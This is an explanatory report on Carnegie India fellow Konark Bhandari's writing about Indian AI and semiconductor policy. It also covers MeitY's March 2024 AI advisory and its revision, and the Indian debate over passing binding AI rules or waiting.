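# Konark Bhandari on India's Domestic AI Policy

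## Who is Konark Bhandari, and what has he written about AI in India?

Konark Bhandari is a lawyer and a fellow at Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, where he works in the Technology and Society Program. He writes on semiconductors, export controls, the space industry and competition law for digital platforms. He came to artificial intelligence mostly through his work on chips. His two main essays on Indian AI policy, both from 2026, are about where India will get "compute", the processing power used to train and run AI models, and whether it can make some of the hardware itself. He has written much less about the rules that AI developers should follow.

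### Career

Bhandari studied law at Symbiosis Law School in Pune and took a master's degree in corporate and financial services law at the National University of Singapore. His official biography, Carnegie India's *Konark Bhandari*, lists several years in Singapore with the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in its South Asia practice and its telecom, media and technology team. He also worked at the Competition Commission of India, the country's antitrust regulator. He sat on a committee for its think tank on digital markets, and in the chairperson's office he gave briefings on live cases and wrote speeches. He came to Carnegie India from the Centre for the Digital Future, where as a fellow he compared how different countries regulate technology platforms.

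Bhandari turned to hardware early in his time at Carnegie India. In February 2022 he hosted an episode of its podcast, *Interpreting India*, with the head of the chipmaker NXP's Indian business. The notes to that episode, *Semiconductor Supply Chains with Sanjay Gupta*, describe Bhandari as an associate fellow with a background in antitrust who was now researching semiconductor supply chains. In a later episode, *Stephen Ezell on Cultivating a Robust Semiconductor Environment*, he and his guest discussed why India has struggled to develop its own chip-design industry despite having, by the programme's figure, about 30 percent of the world's chip-design talent. American and Indian industry associations later acknowledged his contributions in their joint assessment of India's readiness to make chips. Carnegie Europe's *Konark Bhandari*, a copy of the same biography, features one paper, which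 is on the geopolitics of semiconductors.

Carnegie India was founded in 2016 and is part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's international network. Its scholars work on technology, political economy and security. It has no official role in Indian policy, so Bhandari writes about the government's AI programme as an outsider.

### Who makes AI policy in India

The lead ministry is the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). It oversees the rules for online platforms and runs the IndiaAI Mission, a programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024 to fund compute, models, data, skills, startups and safety work. The ministry and the mission are closely tied. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) names Abhishek Singh as both an additional secretary in the ministry and chief executive of IndiaAI. MeitY also houses the government's incentive scheme for chip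 factories, which is one reason an expert on semiconductors writes about AI policy.

MeitY sometimes issues advisories, notices setting out what it expects of companies. These are not binding rules under Indian law, according to *India's foray into regulating AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In the advisory that drew the most attention, issued in March 2024, MeitY told platforms to seek its permission before releasing "under-tested" AI models. It soon withdrew that advisory, as Nachiappan (2024) recounts in *India's Nimble AI Approach*.

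A second centre of policy is the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's chief adviser on science. The office publishes reports and white papers and does not regulate anyone. Bhandari (2026), in *Build, Not Buy*, counts five government papers on AI between January 2025 and March 2026, and four of them came from this office:

- a report on developing AI governance guidelines (January 2025);
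- a white paper on wider access to AI infrastructure (December 2025);
- a white paper on "techno-legal" governance, meaning that developers build legal duties and their enforcement into the design of a system;
- a white paper on Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other applications run (March 2026).

MeitY published the fifth, a paper on AI governance, in November 2025.

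Other regulators already police a sector or a type of conduct, such as the Reserve Bank of India for banks. The most relevant to Bhandari's work is his former employer, the Competition Commission. It published a market study of AI in September 2025, according to *Can India's Balanced Approach to AI Regulation Foster Innovation Without Stifling Progress?*, an article from ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, that welcomed the study as prudent. The commission saw signs of concentration in the AI economy but preferred to step in only once someone had proved harm, and it suggested that AI firms audit themselves in the meantime. A critic writing in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, doubted that enforcement after the fact could move fast enough in digital markets.

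### What he has written

Between May 2023 and July 2026, Bhandari published nine pieces that touch on AI, the hardware behind it or the regulation of large technology firms. Six are about chips or compute, and two are about competition law. The ninth, an introduction to a collection, has three sentences on AI. None of the pieces is mainly about rules for AI, and none is about the March 2024 advisory.

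- In *Is India "Ready" for Semiconductor Manufacturing?* (May 2023), Bhandari wrote that India had built its technological strength largely on software and that it might be time to look at hardware.
- In *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls* (November 2023), he asked how India could keep its access to advanced chips while other countries tightened their export licensing.
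- In *Assessing the "New" Approach to Antitrust Law* (April 2024), he began a series on proposed competition rules for digital markets.
- To *A Tech Policy Planning Guide for India* (November 2024), a collection by eight contributors, he gave the introduction, a chapter on semiconductor strategy and a chapter on the draft Digital Competition Bill.
- In "India's AI Compute Question", his essay in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (April 2026), he argued that India should gain bargaining power by supplying parts of the AI hardware chain that other countries need.
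- In *India's Semiconductor Ecosystem Is Maturing—and ASML Is Taking Notice* (June 2026), he discussed an agreement between Tata Electronics and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print chips.
- In *Build, Not Buy* (July 2026), he criticised the IndiaAI Mission for buying compute when it should be building the capacity to produce it.

He also hosted a podcast conversation in May 2024, *Karl Mehta on India's Tech-Driven Future* (Bhandari and Mehta, 2024), which covered the national AI mission among other topics. The opinions in its published summary are those of Mehta, an investor and entrepreneur.

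The 2023 essay on export controls barely mentions AI, referring only to AI chips, but the concern it raises recurs in everything Bhandari later wrote about compute. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands followed with controls that named no country, which Bhandari saw as a danger for India because Japanese or Dutch officials could now refuse a licence to any buyer. He also did not expect India to benefit from the controls as some countries had benefited from American tariffs on China. Tariffs help competitors in countries such as Vietnam by raising the price of Chinese goods, whereas export controls cut off a product that may have no other supplier. His remedies were mostly diplomatic. He pointed to the Strategic Trade Dialogue that India and the United States had announced in March 2023, and he warned India against becoming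 a route for sanctioned Russian buyers to obtain microchips.

In his 2024 chapter on semiconductors, Bhandari called for separate incentives for firms that supply components to chip plants, because the main subsidy scheme left them out. He also called for lower import tariffs in the short run. Citing an industry association, he noted that 52.8 percent of India's electronics imports were subject to some tariff, which raises costs for companies that assemble phones in India.

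His most developed thinking about regulation is in competition law. In March 2024, a government committee published a proposal for a Digital Competition Bill. Under the bill, the Competition Commission would designate certain large firms in advance and forbid them nine practices, including bundling products and imposing exclusive tie-ups. Lawyers call such rules ex ante because they apply before anyone has shown harm. In April 2024, Bhandari called the search for new models of competition regulation "a welcome change". He wrote that digital markets have strong network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join it), which usually lead to "tipping", the point at which only a few firms are left. He promised to check whether the suspect practices also had benefits.

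By November, after reviewing five years of the commission's orders, Bhandari was more sceptical of the bill. He found that the nine practices were indeed becoming more common. But the commission could already open cases on its own initiative, and it had done so in only two digital-market cases involving these practices, one of which it soon dismissed. Much of the delay arose on appeal. A case that the matchmaking site Bharat Matrimony brought against Google had spent six years before the appeals tribunal, and the bill would send appeals through the same process. The commission could also issue interim orders to stop harmful conduct while a case ran, but it decided only six interim-order cases in the five years he examined, three in 2020–21 and three in 2021–22. He added that the bill's threshold of 10 million users was low enough to cover Indian startups. He concluded that legislators should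 call for ex ante rules only after they have clearly identified gaps in the existing law.

Bhandari's argument about appeals is strong, because a new statute that kept the old appeals process would have the same delays. The figures on interim orders are harder to interpret. The commission may have neglected a useful power, as he suspects, or complainants may find the legal test for an interim order too hard to meet, in which case a new law might help. He does not settle which explanation is right. The chapter deals with platforms such as Google and the travel site MakeMyTrip, and he does not extend its argument to AI.

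Bhandari has written about AI rules themselves a few sentences at a time. In three sentences of the introduction to the 2024 guide, he passes on his colleagues' advice to find out whether AI brings new risks, look for market failure (when private incentives alone lead to a bad result for society) before regulating, and audit the compute India already has. He writes as an editor summarising other people's chapters, saying, for instance, that the recommendation on market failure "has been offered".

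*Build, Not Buy* presents more of Bhandari's own views. He calls the government's five AI papers "significant outcomes" but complains that most of them treat compute as something to procure. He does not assess what the papers would require of AI developers. In one passage he draws on both his fields, warning that big AI companies could bundle their models with their own apps, or with telecom plans and cloud storage, and leave Indian developers without fair access.

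In the same essay he comes closest to discussing AI safety. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities, to about forty organisations, none of them Indian. Bhandari thinks India might have earned early access if it had built safety institutes, frameworks for testing models and better security infrastructure. He treats safety institutions as a way to obtain foreign models and says nothing about what they might do for the Indian public. His evidence is suggestive but thin. By his count the only recipient outside the United States was the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, which is a public testing body but also belongs to a close American ally. He does not discuss the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which IndiaAI announced in January 2025 as a hub for research projects with universities and companies.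 It is unclear whether he considers that institute too weak to count or not yet a working body.

### What his colleagues wrote

Bhandari's name comes first on the 2024 guide, and a reader who cites the whole collection as his will credit him with arguments that other people made. The individual chapters carry these bylines:

| Chapter of the 2024 guide | Author |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Konark Bhandari |
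| Building a Tech-First India | Ajay Kumar |
| AI in India: Regulate or Wait? | Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu |
| Enabling Access to Compute | Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu |
| (Chapter on technology cooperation between India and the United States) | Arun K. Singh |
| The Next Steps for India's Semiconductor Strategy | Konark Bhandari |
| Biotechnology Innovation Ecosystem in India | Shruti Sharma |
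| Increasing India's Space Exports | Tejas Bharadwaj |
| India's Cyber Challenge in the Digital Transition | Raj Shukla |
| The Digital Competition Bill | Konark Bhandari |

Mohanty and Sahu thus wrote both chapters devoted to AI, including the one on compute. Bhandari wrote about compute under his own name only later.

Carnegie India's essays on AI safety institutes are also by people other than Bhandari. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) examined whether India needs one. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024) sketched what an Indian version might look like. Bharadwaj also wrote the essay on AI safety in the April 2026 collection, and Nidhi Singh wrote the introduction.

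Carnegie states in its publications that it takes no institutional positions on public policy and that the views are the authors' own, so none of this work represents a Carnegie position. The 2024 guide, for example, includes opposing views on AI law. Kumar, a former defence secretary, wants India to draft rule-based AI legislation, while Mohanty and Sahu, in the next chapter, call new AI regulations premature.

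## What did the March 2024 advisory require, and why was it revised?

MeitY's demand that companies seek permission for under-tested AI models lasted two weeks. On 15 March 2024, the ministry dropped the demand but kept most of the advisory and made parts of it stricter.

### From deepfakes to Gemini

Both versions of the advisory rest on rules for online platforms. India's Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) shields "intermediaries", services that store, carry or host other people's content, from liability for what their users post. To keep this protection, known as safe harbour, an intermediary must carry out the "due diligence" required by the IT Rules, a set of regulations from 2021. Rule 3(1)(b) lists eleven types of content that users may not share, including misinformation and impersonation.

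In late 2023, MeitY began pressing companies to carry out these duties as a remedy for deepfakes, realistic but fake images, video or audio made with AI. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, describes a November notice that required the largest social media services to take down a deepfake within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected. A broader notice followed on 26 December. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, summarised it for Parliament in a written answer, MeitY's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024). Services had to remind users of the prohibited content at every login, remove misinformation (including deepfakes), let people report violations inside the app, and keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. A service that fell short would automatically lose safe harbour. All the directions Chandrasekhar listed concerned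 content and advertising on a service, not when a company could release an AI model.

In February 2024, a journalist posted screenshots in which Google's chatbot Gemini, asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, replied that he was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Mukherji reported in *Google AI's answer on whether Modi is 'fascist' sparks outrage in India* that the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky had not produced similar answers. According to a news agency report in Udayavani's *Is Modi fascist?* (2024), Chandrasekhar wrote on X on 23 February that the reply directly violated Rule 3(1)(b) and several provisions of the criminal code. Google answered that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics. The Tribune quoted the minister's reply: "Sorry, unreliable does not exempt you from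 law".

A week later, an official notice used "unreliable" as a category of AI model. A general election was due to begin on 19 April. Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* suggests that the Gemini dispute may have prompted the notice, and the timing and shared vocabulary make that likely. The notice does not mention Google or Gemini and is framed as a continuation of the December one.

### The two versions

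MeitY's advisory of 1 March, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), was two pages long and came from the ministry's cyber law group. Its most disputed clause covered AI models, software and algorithms that were "under-testing / unreliable". Most commentators wrote "under-tested" instead, which has a slightly different meaning, because a product in public trial is still under testing even if its maker has already checked it carefully.

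| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in testing or "unreliable" | Companies need the government's explicit permission and must label the output as possibly wrong | Companies need only the label |
| Warning to users | A consent pop-up may carry the warning | A consent pop-up or an equivalent may carry it |
| Unlawful content | AI tools must not let users share content that breaks Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | The same, plus content that breaks any other law in force |
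| Bias and elections | Services must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of the electoral process | The same |
| Synthetic content that could mislead | It must carry a permanent label or metadata (data embedded in the file) that can help trace where it came from | It must carry a label or metadata, which must also identify any user or computer that later alters it |
| Reporting | Services must report to MeitY within 15 days on what they have done | No report |

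Both versions took effect at once, and both threatened prosecution under the IT Act and criminal law.

Lawyers disagree about how the revision changed the requirements for marking synthetic content. The law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* treats the duty to identify whoever alters a file as an addition to the older duty to identify its first creator. A side-by-side comparison by another firm, Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, presents it as a replacement. Under either reading, the advisories greatly extended an existing power. The IT Rules required only significant social media intermediaries (those with at least five million registered users in India) to help trace the originator of a message, and only for serious matters such as state security or child sexual abuse material. MeitY wanted services of every size to put traceable marks on any synthetic content that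 could mislead.

The revision also kept the clause on bias and elections, although it was at least as hard to obey as the permission rule. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, points out that bias can enter a system at any stage from design to deployment, and that some of it appears only in use. Many Indian languages give nouns a grammatical gender, for example, so a test for gender bias designed for English will not work for them. The legal blog IPRMENTLAW asked whether a factual statement about a political leader could count as a threat to the electoral process. The government had objected to something close to this in Gemini's answer, and the revised advisory does not resolve the question.

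### Was the advisory binding?

Sinha describes advisories as clarifications of existing provisions. Chandrasekhar and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior IT minister, both said that compliance with this one was voluntary, according to JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models*. But the text says that companies "must" have explicit permission, requires compliance "with immediate effect" and warns of criminal penalties.

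Tripathy explains how a non-binding notice could still hurt a company. Safe harbour depends on due diligence under Rule 3, and the advisory sets out what MeitY thinks due diligence means when a service uses AI. Ignoring the advisory breaks no rule in itself, but the same conduct may also breach Rule 3, which the government can enforce. The overlap is clearest for misinformation, which Rule 3 already prohibits. The advisory only adds that AI tools can spread it.

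This argument does not apply to the permission requirement. Tripathy calls it arguably an overreach, since nothing in the IT Act empowered the ministry to license AI tools. So on 15 March MeitY dropped the permission requirement, which had the weakest legal basis, and kept several clauses that could rest on the Rules.

It is also unclear whether an AI developer is an intermediary. The IT Act defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service relating to that record. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer may not fit this definition. *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (Internet Governance Project, 2024) notes that the 2021 Rules do not explicitly cover AI models and says a court challenge is possible. A lawyer interviewed for *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) said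 that the Act's categories were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI.

Tripathy, by contrast, treats ChatGPT as an intermediary to which the advisory applies directly. She expects the advisory to affect other developers through their contracts, because an intermediary that uses someone else's model will want warranties, audits and compensation for any trouble the model causes. On that view, the narrow legal definition protects developers less than it seems to. When Sinha wrote in March 2024, seventeen petitions challenging the constitutionality of the Rules themselves were also before Indian courts.

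### Objections and replies

Startups objected first and loudest. Nachiappan recounts that they warned the permission rule could put them out of business before they had a working product, and would favour large firms able to afford compliance staff. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Others spoke of a new "license-raj", a reference to the permit system that governed Indian industry for decades after independence.

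Lawyers were more troubled by how the rule would work in practice. MeitY had not defined "unreliable". Tripathy observed that India had no testing standard, certificate or recognised laboratory that a company could use to show its model was reliable. The notice also did not explain how to apply for permission or what to submit. Read literally, the clause covered every chatbot, since none could guarantee accurate answers. The revision left "unreliable" undefined, but a company that wrongly judged its model reliable now risked omitting a warning label rather than launching without permission.

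Chandrasekhar replied on X on 4 March. In one post he said the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and not to startups. In another he presented prior approval as protection for companies, which could otherwise face liability if they put an untested model on the public internet and it caused harm or enabled unlawful content. The Decoder reports that he compared this to an insurance policy against consumer lawsuits and said nobody should confuse the public internet with a sandbox.

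The minister's posts added to the confusion. The advisory was addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms" and had no exemption for small firms. Neither the Act nor the Rules defines "platform", so "significant platform" had no settled meaning. IAPP reported doubts about whether remarks from a minister's personal account could change an official notice, and Tripathy advised all intermediaries to follow the revised version until MeitY formally said otherwise.

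Sinha's deeper objection to the insurance argument was that, if permission merely protected companies from liabilities they already had, it was unclear what law allowed MeitY to grant that protection or why startups should go without it. Chandrasekhar had described the permission as a favour to companies but the startup exemption as relief from a burden, and the two explanations are hard to reconcile.

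Some critics of the exemption were more concerned about harm to users than about startups' costs. The Internet Governance Project pointed to Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched shortly before the dispute, whose answers were also full of errors and invented facts but drew far less attention than Gemini's. A rule based on company size would do nothing about a small company's bad model. This objection is sound, but size probably explains less of the difference in attention than subject matter does, since Krutrim's failures were ordinary inaccuracies and the row over Gemini was about the prime minister.

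CeRAI's *Beyond the AI Advisory* called the original advisory timely, given how quickly companies were releasing generative AI tools before an election, and described the back and forth that followed as regrettable. Bhandari does not appear to have commented publicly on either version. Carnegie India's *India Tech Tracker* (2024) summarised a newspaper report of the reversal, but the entry is unsigned and offers no opinion.

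### Why the ministry changed course

MeitY did not publicly explain why it dropped the permission rule. The new notice said that technology firms were often negligent in their due diligence, according to a news agency report in LatestLY's *Govt Removes Permit Requirement for Untested AI Models, Calls for Labelling Content* (2024). That is a reason to issue an advisory, and if anything a strict one. The law firm AZB & Partners wrote in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) that the change was "presumably" due to "industry concerns".

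Nachiappan, a research fellow at the National University of Singapore, saw the reversal as a sign of good government. In his account, the ministry noticed that its rule was unworkable, withdrew it within two weeks and returned responsibility to the companies, while keeping the means to act if AI tools spread misinformation. He also liked that India was responding to its own market and firms instead of copying rules from richer countries. He expected the change to encourage companies such as OpenAI and Google to bring untested models to India, which would speed up adoption.

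The speed is hard to dispute. But Nachiappan describes the revised advisory as an emphasis on self-regulation, which understates what it kept. The duties on bias, elections and marking remained, as did the wider definition of unlawful content and the threat of prosecution. His account also explains the second notice much better than the first. A nimble government can correct an error quickly, but that doesn't explain why the ministry issued a licensing rule with no definitions or application process.

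Mohanty and Sahu attribute this to disagreement within the government, whose approach they call "fragmented". They interviewed seventeen people who work on AI policy in India, including senior officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. MeitY favours a light touch, but other officials want more control, and one who helped to frame AI policy told them that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. An official also suggested that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence and had not originated in MeitY.

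If that is right, MeitY seems to have used the criticism as an excuse to return to the policy it preferred, rather than learned from it. But the only evidence is one anonymous official's account, and the paper does not name the agency. By the time of the interview, the advisory had clearly gone badly, and an official sympathetic to MeitY had a motive to blame someone else. MeitY's cyber law group also issued the advisory, and MeitY's junior minister defended it in public for days. Another agency may well have asked for the rule, but MeitY did not act as if it was reluctant to issue it.

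Haste is another possible explanation. Before the revision, Sinha compared the advisory to a draft encryption policy that the government published in 2015. The government withdrew that policy within a month and blamed a junior officer for the drafting. Haste and internal disagreement could easily both have contributed, since a notice that one agency wants and another has to write is likely to be vague.

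The revised advisory was still in force in November 2024, when Mohanty and Sahu published their paper. The lasting effect on companies was uncertainty. AZB & Partners (2025) listed the episode among the swings between a hands-off approach and direct intervention that had made Indian policy unpredictable for AI developers. MeitY consulted more widely the next time, on its November 2025 governance guidelines. The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

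## Should India pass binding AI rules or wait?

Bhandari's only advice on when to regulate AI comes from a chapter by Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu, "AI in India: Regulate or Wait?". In the introduction to the 2024 guide by Bhandari and colleagues, he relays two of the chapter's steps for the government to take before it regulates: find out whether AI raises "novel or unique risks", and assess how likely market failure is. He leaves out another of its steps, checking what existing law already covers. The omission is odd, because he pressed that question harder than any other in his own chapter on competition law.

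### The case for waiting

Mohanty and Sahu ask what new danger demands urgent regulation now, given that AI has existed since the 1950s. Generative tools may have worsened misinformation and bias on social media, but India already has ways of dealing with both, and new rules would have to justify their compliance costs. Mohanty and Sahu cite an interim report in which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sorted AI risks into malicious use, unintended consequences and structural risks, and admitted that nobody can foresee every risk. They therefore narrow the question to new risks that a government can reasonably anticipate. They want India to base its assessment on local conditions, such as how widely people use AI, how much consumers understand it and what rights they have.

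They recommend reviewing all existing law that might apply to AI, from the constitution to the rules on privacy and product liability. Some gaps would need only a small amendment. To deal with deepfakes, for example, the government could update or reinterpret the IT Act and the criminal code. Copyright would need a thorough review, because AI systems generate content from protected works. New provisions that duplicate existing ones would add lawsuits to courts that already have too many.

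Mohanty and Sahu turn last to market studies, which would show which companies cause a harm, which could prevent it and what incentives each has. These findings would help lawmakers decide which companies to regulate and above what size. They would also matter if the government wanted to set how AI companies share revenue with publishers, which the two sides normally settle by contract. By 2024, the IT minister had already said that a new "AI law" would cover this. Mohanty and Sahu conclude that "now is not the right time to regulate".

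The legal review is the strongest part of this argument because it can be completed, and its results would be useful even if Parliament went on to legislate. The test of novelty is weaker. Impersonation is an old offence, but once anyone can make a convincing deepfake in minutes, a remedy that depends on individual complaints may fail because there are too many to handle. Mohanty and Sahu partly concede this when they suggest amending the law on deepfakes.

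### Kumar's case for a law

Ajay Kumar, a former defence secretary, argues the opposite one chapter earlier. He wants legislation to build public trust in AI. He contrasts the European Union's AI Act, which imposes specific obligations, with the approach of the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan, where developers interpret broad principles and choose their own safeguards. He thinks specific obligations would suit India "given India's current awareness of AI governance". He would have a committee under an eminent retired Supreme Court judge draft the law, because AI affects many sectors and the drafters would need to know Indian law well.

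Kumar does not explain the phrase about awareness, although his preference rests on it. He may mean that broad principles only work where companies and officials already know how to apply them. That is a fair worry, but he doesn't name any duty the law should include or any harm it should prevent. He is also much more supportive of rules for AI than of rules for digital competition. In the same chapter, he warns that the ex ante rules in the draft Digital Competition Bill could bring back the license-raj and slow innovation, but he doesn't say why a rule-based AI law would avoid the same risks.

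The two chapters are closer in practice than their conclusions suggest. Kumar's committee would need time, and it would probably have to start with the legal review that Mohanty and Sahu recommend. The main disagreement is over whether to legislate if the evidence is still incomplete when the committee finishes. Kumar presumably would, and Mohanty and Sahu would not.

### What Bhandari's view of competition law suggests

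Bhandari has not said whether India should pass binding AI rules or wait, but his chapter on the Digital Competition Bill shows how he judges a proposal for ex ante rules. The committee behind the bill argued that the Competition Commission needed better tools to detect harmful conduct early and that the existing law was too slow. Bhandari checked both claims against the commission's record. He found that the commission had sent every case involving the nine practices to its investigators, and that three of those cases had ended in final orders against the company. He blamed the delays mostly on the appeals process, which the bill kept.

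Applying the same method to AI would put him nearer to Mohanty and Sahu than to Kumar. Mohanty and Sahu say that market studies would help show whether AI needs ex ante rules, and they connect this question to the debate over the competition bill.

The parallel is imperfect because Bhandari could study a regulator with broad powers and five years of orders. No Indian regulator has comparable authority over AI developers as such, so India has no similar record. If officials have brought few cases against developers, the reason may be that existing law is working well or that no official is responsible for bringing them.

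### What evidence would end the wait?

Mohanty and Sahu say what kinds of evidence they want but not how much. They also set no deadline, ask nobody to collect it and describe no finding that would change their minds, so a government could accept their whole argument and never legislate.

The Competition Commission of India has since released one piece of evidence, the market study that Mohanty and Sahu had mentioned it was preparing. ICLE dates the study to September 2025, but the commission released it on 6 October, according to the official announcement, the Press Information Bureau's *Competition Commission of India Releases Market Study Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Management Development Institute in Gurgaon gathered the data for the study, titled *Market Study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, partly by interviewing startups, technology firms, investors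 and experts.

The study found high concentration in the inputs that AI companies need. According to its figures, reproduced by ProMarket, Nvidia has 88 percent of the Indian market for GPUs, the main chips for training AI models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control nearly 65 percent of the compute market and about 46 percent of the data layer. The risks that the researchers identified include collusion through AI, price discrimination, exclusive partnerships and customers being locked into one company's products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Commission released market study report* (2025). But the researchers thought that competition law could deal with several of these practices because it applies to any technology, according to Rediff's *CCI Market Study*. They also suggested a think tank of experts on digital markets. TT&A's *Competition, October 2025*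 (2025) called the result a "light touch".

The study does not settle whether AI needs its own law. Large market shares show only that a few firms could abuse their position. A competition regulator also looks for only some kinds of market failure. For example, a company's unreliable chatbot may harm people who have never used it, and market-share figures would not reveal that harm. The commission did urge companies to be more transparent to reduce "information asymmetry", where a seller knows much more about a product than its buyers. Economists often treat that as a reason to regulate, but the commission asked only for voluntary measures.

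Other evidence is late, including on copyright, the field in which Mohanty and Sahu most clearly wanted a review. A government committee finished a first working paper on AI and copyright in December 2025 and said a second would follow in two months. It had still not prepared the second in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The Delhi High Court had to go ahead without it on 24 July, when it refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI, according to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026). The court took the preliminary view that the Copyright Act's fair dealing exception covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's work for training.

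### What if harm comes first?

Courts can already order companies to undo some harms, though slowly. In August 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered social media platforms to take down deepfakes that falsely linked the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to impropriety over an ethanol programme. The court also asked why the platforms had no effective way to deal with clearly abusive material unless the victim sued. Most people who appear in deepfakes, unlike a cabinet minister, cannot afford to sue.

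Waiting is more dangerous when the damage would be large and hard to reverse, as in an AI-assisted cyberattack on the banking system. India would then have proof that it needed a rule only after the disaster. Mohanty and Sahu argue for regulating only foreseeable risks because nobody can foresee every risk. That uncertainty is at least as good a reason to prepare before the evidence is complete.

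India can do some of that preparation without a new law. In June 2026 the Reserve Bank gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against cyber risks from the most advanced AI. Nadkarni wrote in an earlier column that a deputy governor had confirmed that the authorities were discussing models of the same class as Anthropic's Mythos. The Reserve Bank used powers it already had and acted before anyone had shown harm, which supports the case for relying on existing regulators. But its authority is over financial firms, so it cannot make the developer of a dangerous model test it before release.

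### The two steps applied to the permission rule

The permission rule of March 2024, which briefly required companies to get the government's consent before releasing "unreliable" AI models, can illustrate the two steps. Bhandari has not applied them to this rule, so the analysis that follows is not his opinion.

**Does the rule address a new risk?** The main worry was that chatbots would spread false or unlawful statements, especially before an election. This harm was not new, since the IT Rules already prohibited misinformation. But chatbots were a new source of it, and it was unclear whether their developers counted as intermediaries. A reader who followed only Bhandari's two-step summary might miss this gap in the law. It was still unresolved in the parliamentary session that began in July 2026, when an MP asked whether chatbot services qualify as intermediaries. Nadkarni reports that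 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied that it depends on the service and on what the AI does.

Chatbot misinformation plausibly involves two market failures. Users often cannot tell a false answer from a true one, and misinformation can affect voters who have never used the chatbot. However, the advisory offered no evidence of either failure, and Google had good commercial reasons to correct Gemini after a public row with the government.

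If these failures are real, they justify warning people that an answer may be wrong. They are a poor justification for a licence, especially when there was no test a company could pass to get one. The two steps help a government decide whether to act, but to choose a label over a licence, it must also weigh the drawbacks of each. Together with that comparison, the steps would have led to something like the revised advisory, which kept the warning label and dropped the permission requirement.

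### What India did

For more than a year after the guide appeared, the government mostly built institutions and wrote guidance. In January 2025 it announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, whose job is to promote safety research and develop tests, standards and risk assessment methods suited to India. This is close to the research Mohanty and Sahu wanted. By late July 2026 the IndiaAI Mission was supporting thirteen projects on responsible AI, in areas such as bias, privacy and deepfake detection. The number of projects doesn't measure how often or how badly AI harms people in India.

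MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, issued on 5 November 2025, closely match the "wait" chapter. JSA (2025) notes that they favour existing laws over a new AI act "at this stage" and call for an Indian risk assessment framework based on empirical evidence of harm. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that they also recommend looking for gaps in the law on subjects such as liability, data protection and copyright.

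The resemblance may be more than a coincidence, because Mohanty helped to write them. Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, lists him on the drafting committee, which Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras chaired. Officials, a technology lawyer and a Microsoft researcher also sat on it, so Mohanty was one of several authors. Still, the chapter that Bhandari summarised in two sentences was a good guide to government policy a year later.

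In December 2025 the government told Parliament that the guidelines did not permit unrestricted use of high-risk AI. But it also said that they created no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies (Press Information Bureau, 2025) and left enforcement to each sector's regulators. A company whose AI falls outside every regulator's field would face little supervision. In the same statement, the government said that India did not yet need a "horizontal" AI law, one that covers all sectors (Lokmat Times, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment*).

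Two months later, India adopted binding rules on realistic audio, images and video made or altered with AI. The rules are amendments to the IT Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* describes them as the country's first binding obligations specific to AI. If a court or a competent authority flags such content, a platform must remove it within three hours. Routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational work are exempt. Mohanty and Sahu had proposed this kind of targeted amendment for deepfakes. The amendments have a much firmer legal basis than the 2024 advisory did, but they apply only to intermediaries, so the doubt about developers remains.

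Also in February, New Delhi hosted the India AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series of international meetings that began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. The summit's declaration does not contain the word "safety", which fits the priority India then gave to spreading the use of AI. The omission is weak evidence about domestic law, because many countries had to agree on the text and it is not binding.

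### Is an AI law on the way?

The government's position changed in the first half of 2026. In December 2025 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, had said the government would avoid new AI laws unless they were absolutely necessary, according to Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations*. By April 2026 a new group of ministries, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models and chatbots, according to Aryan (2026) in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*. On 11 June Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a law specific to AI because so much had changed since Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000.

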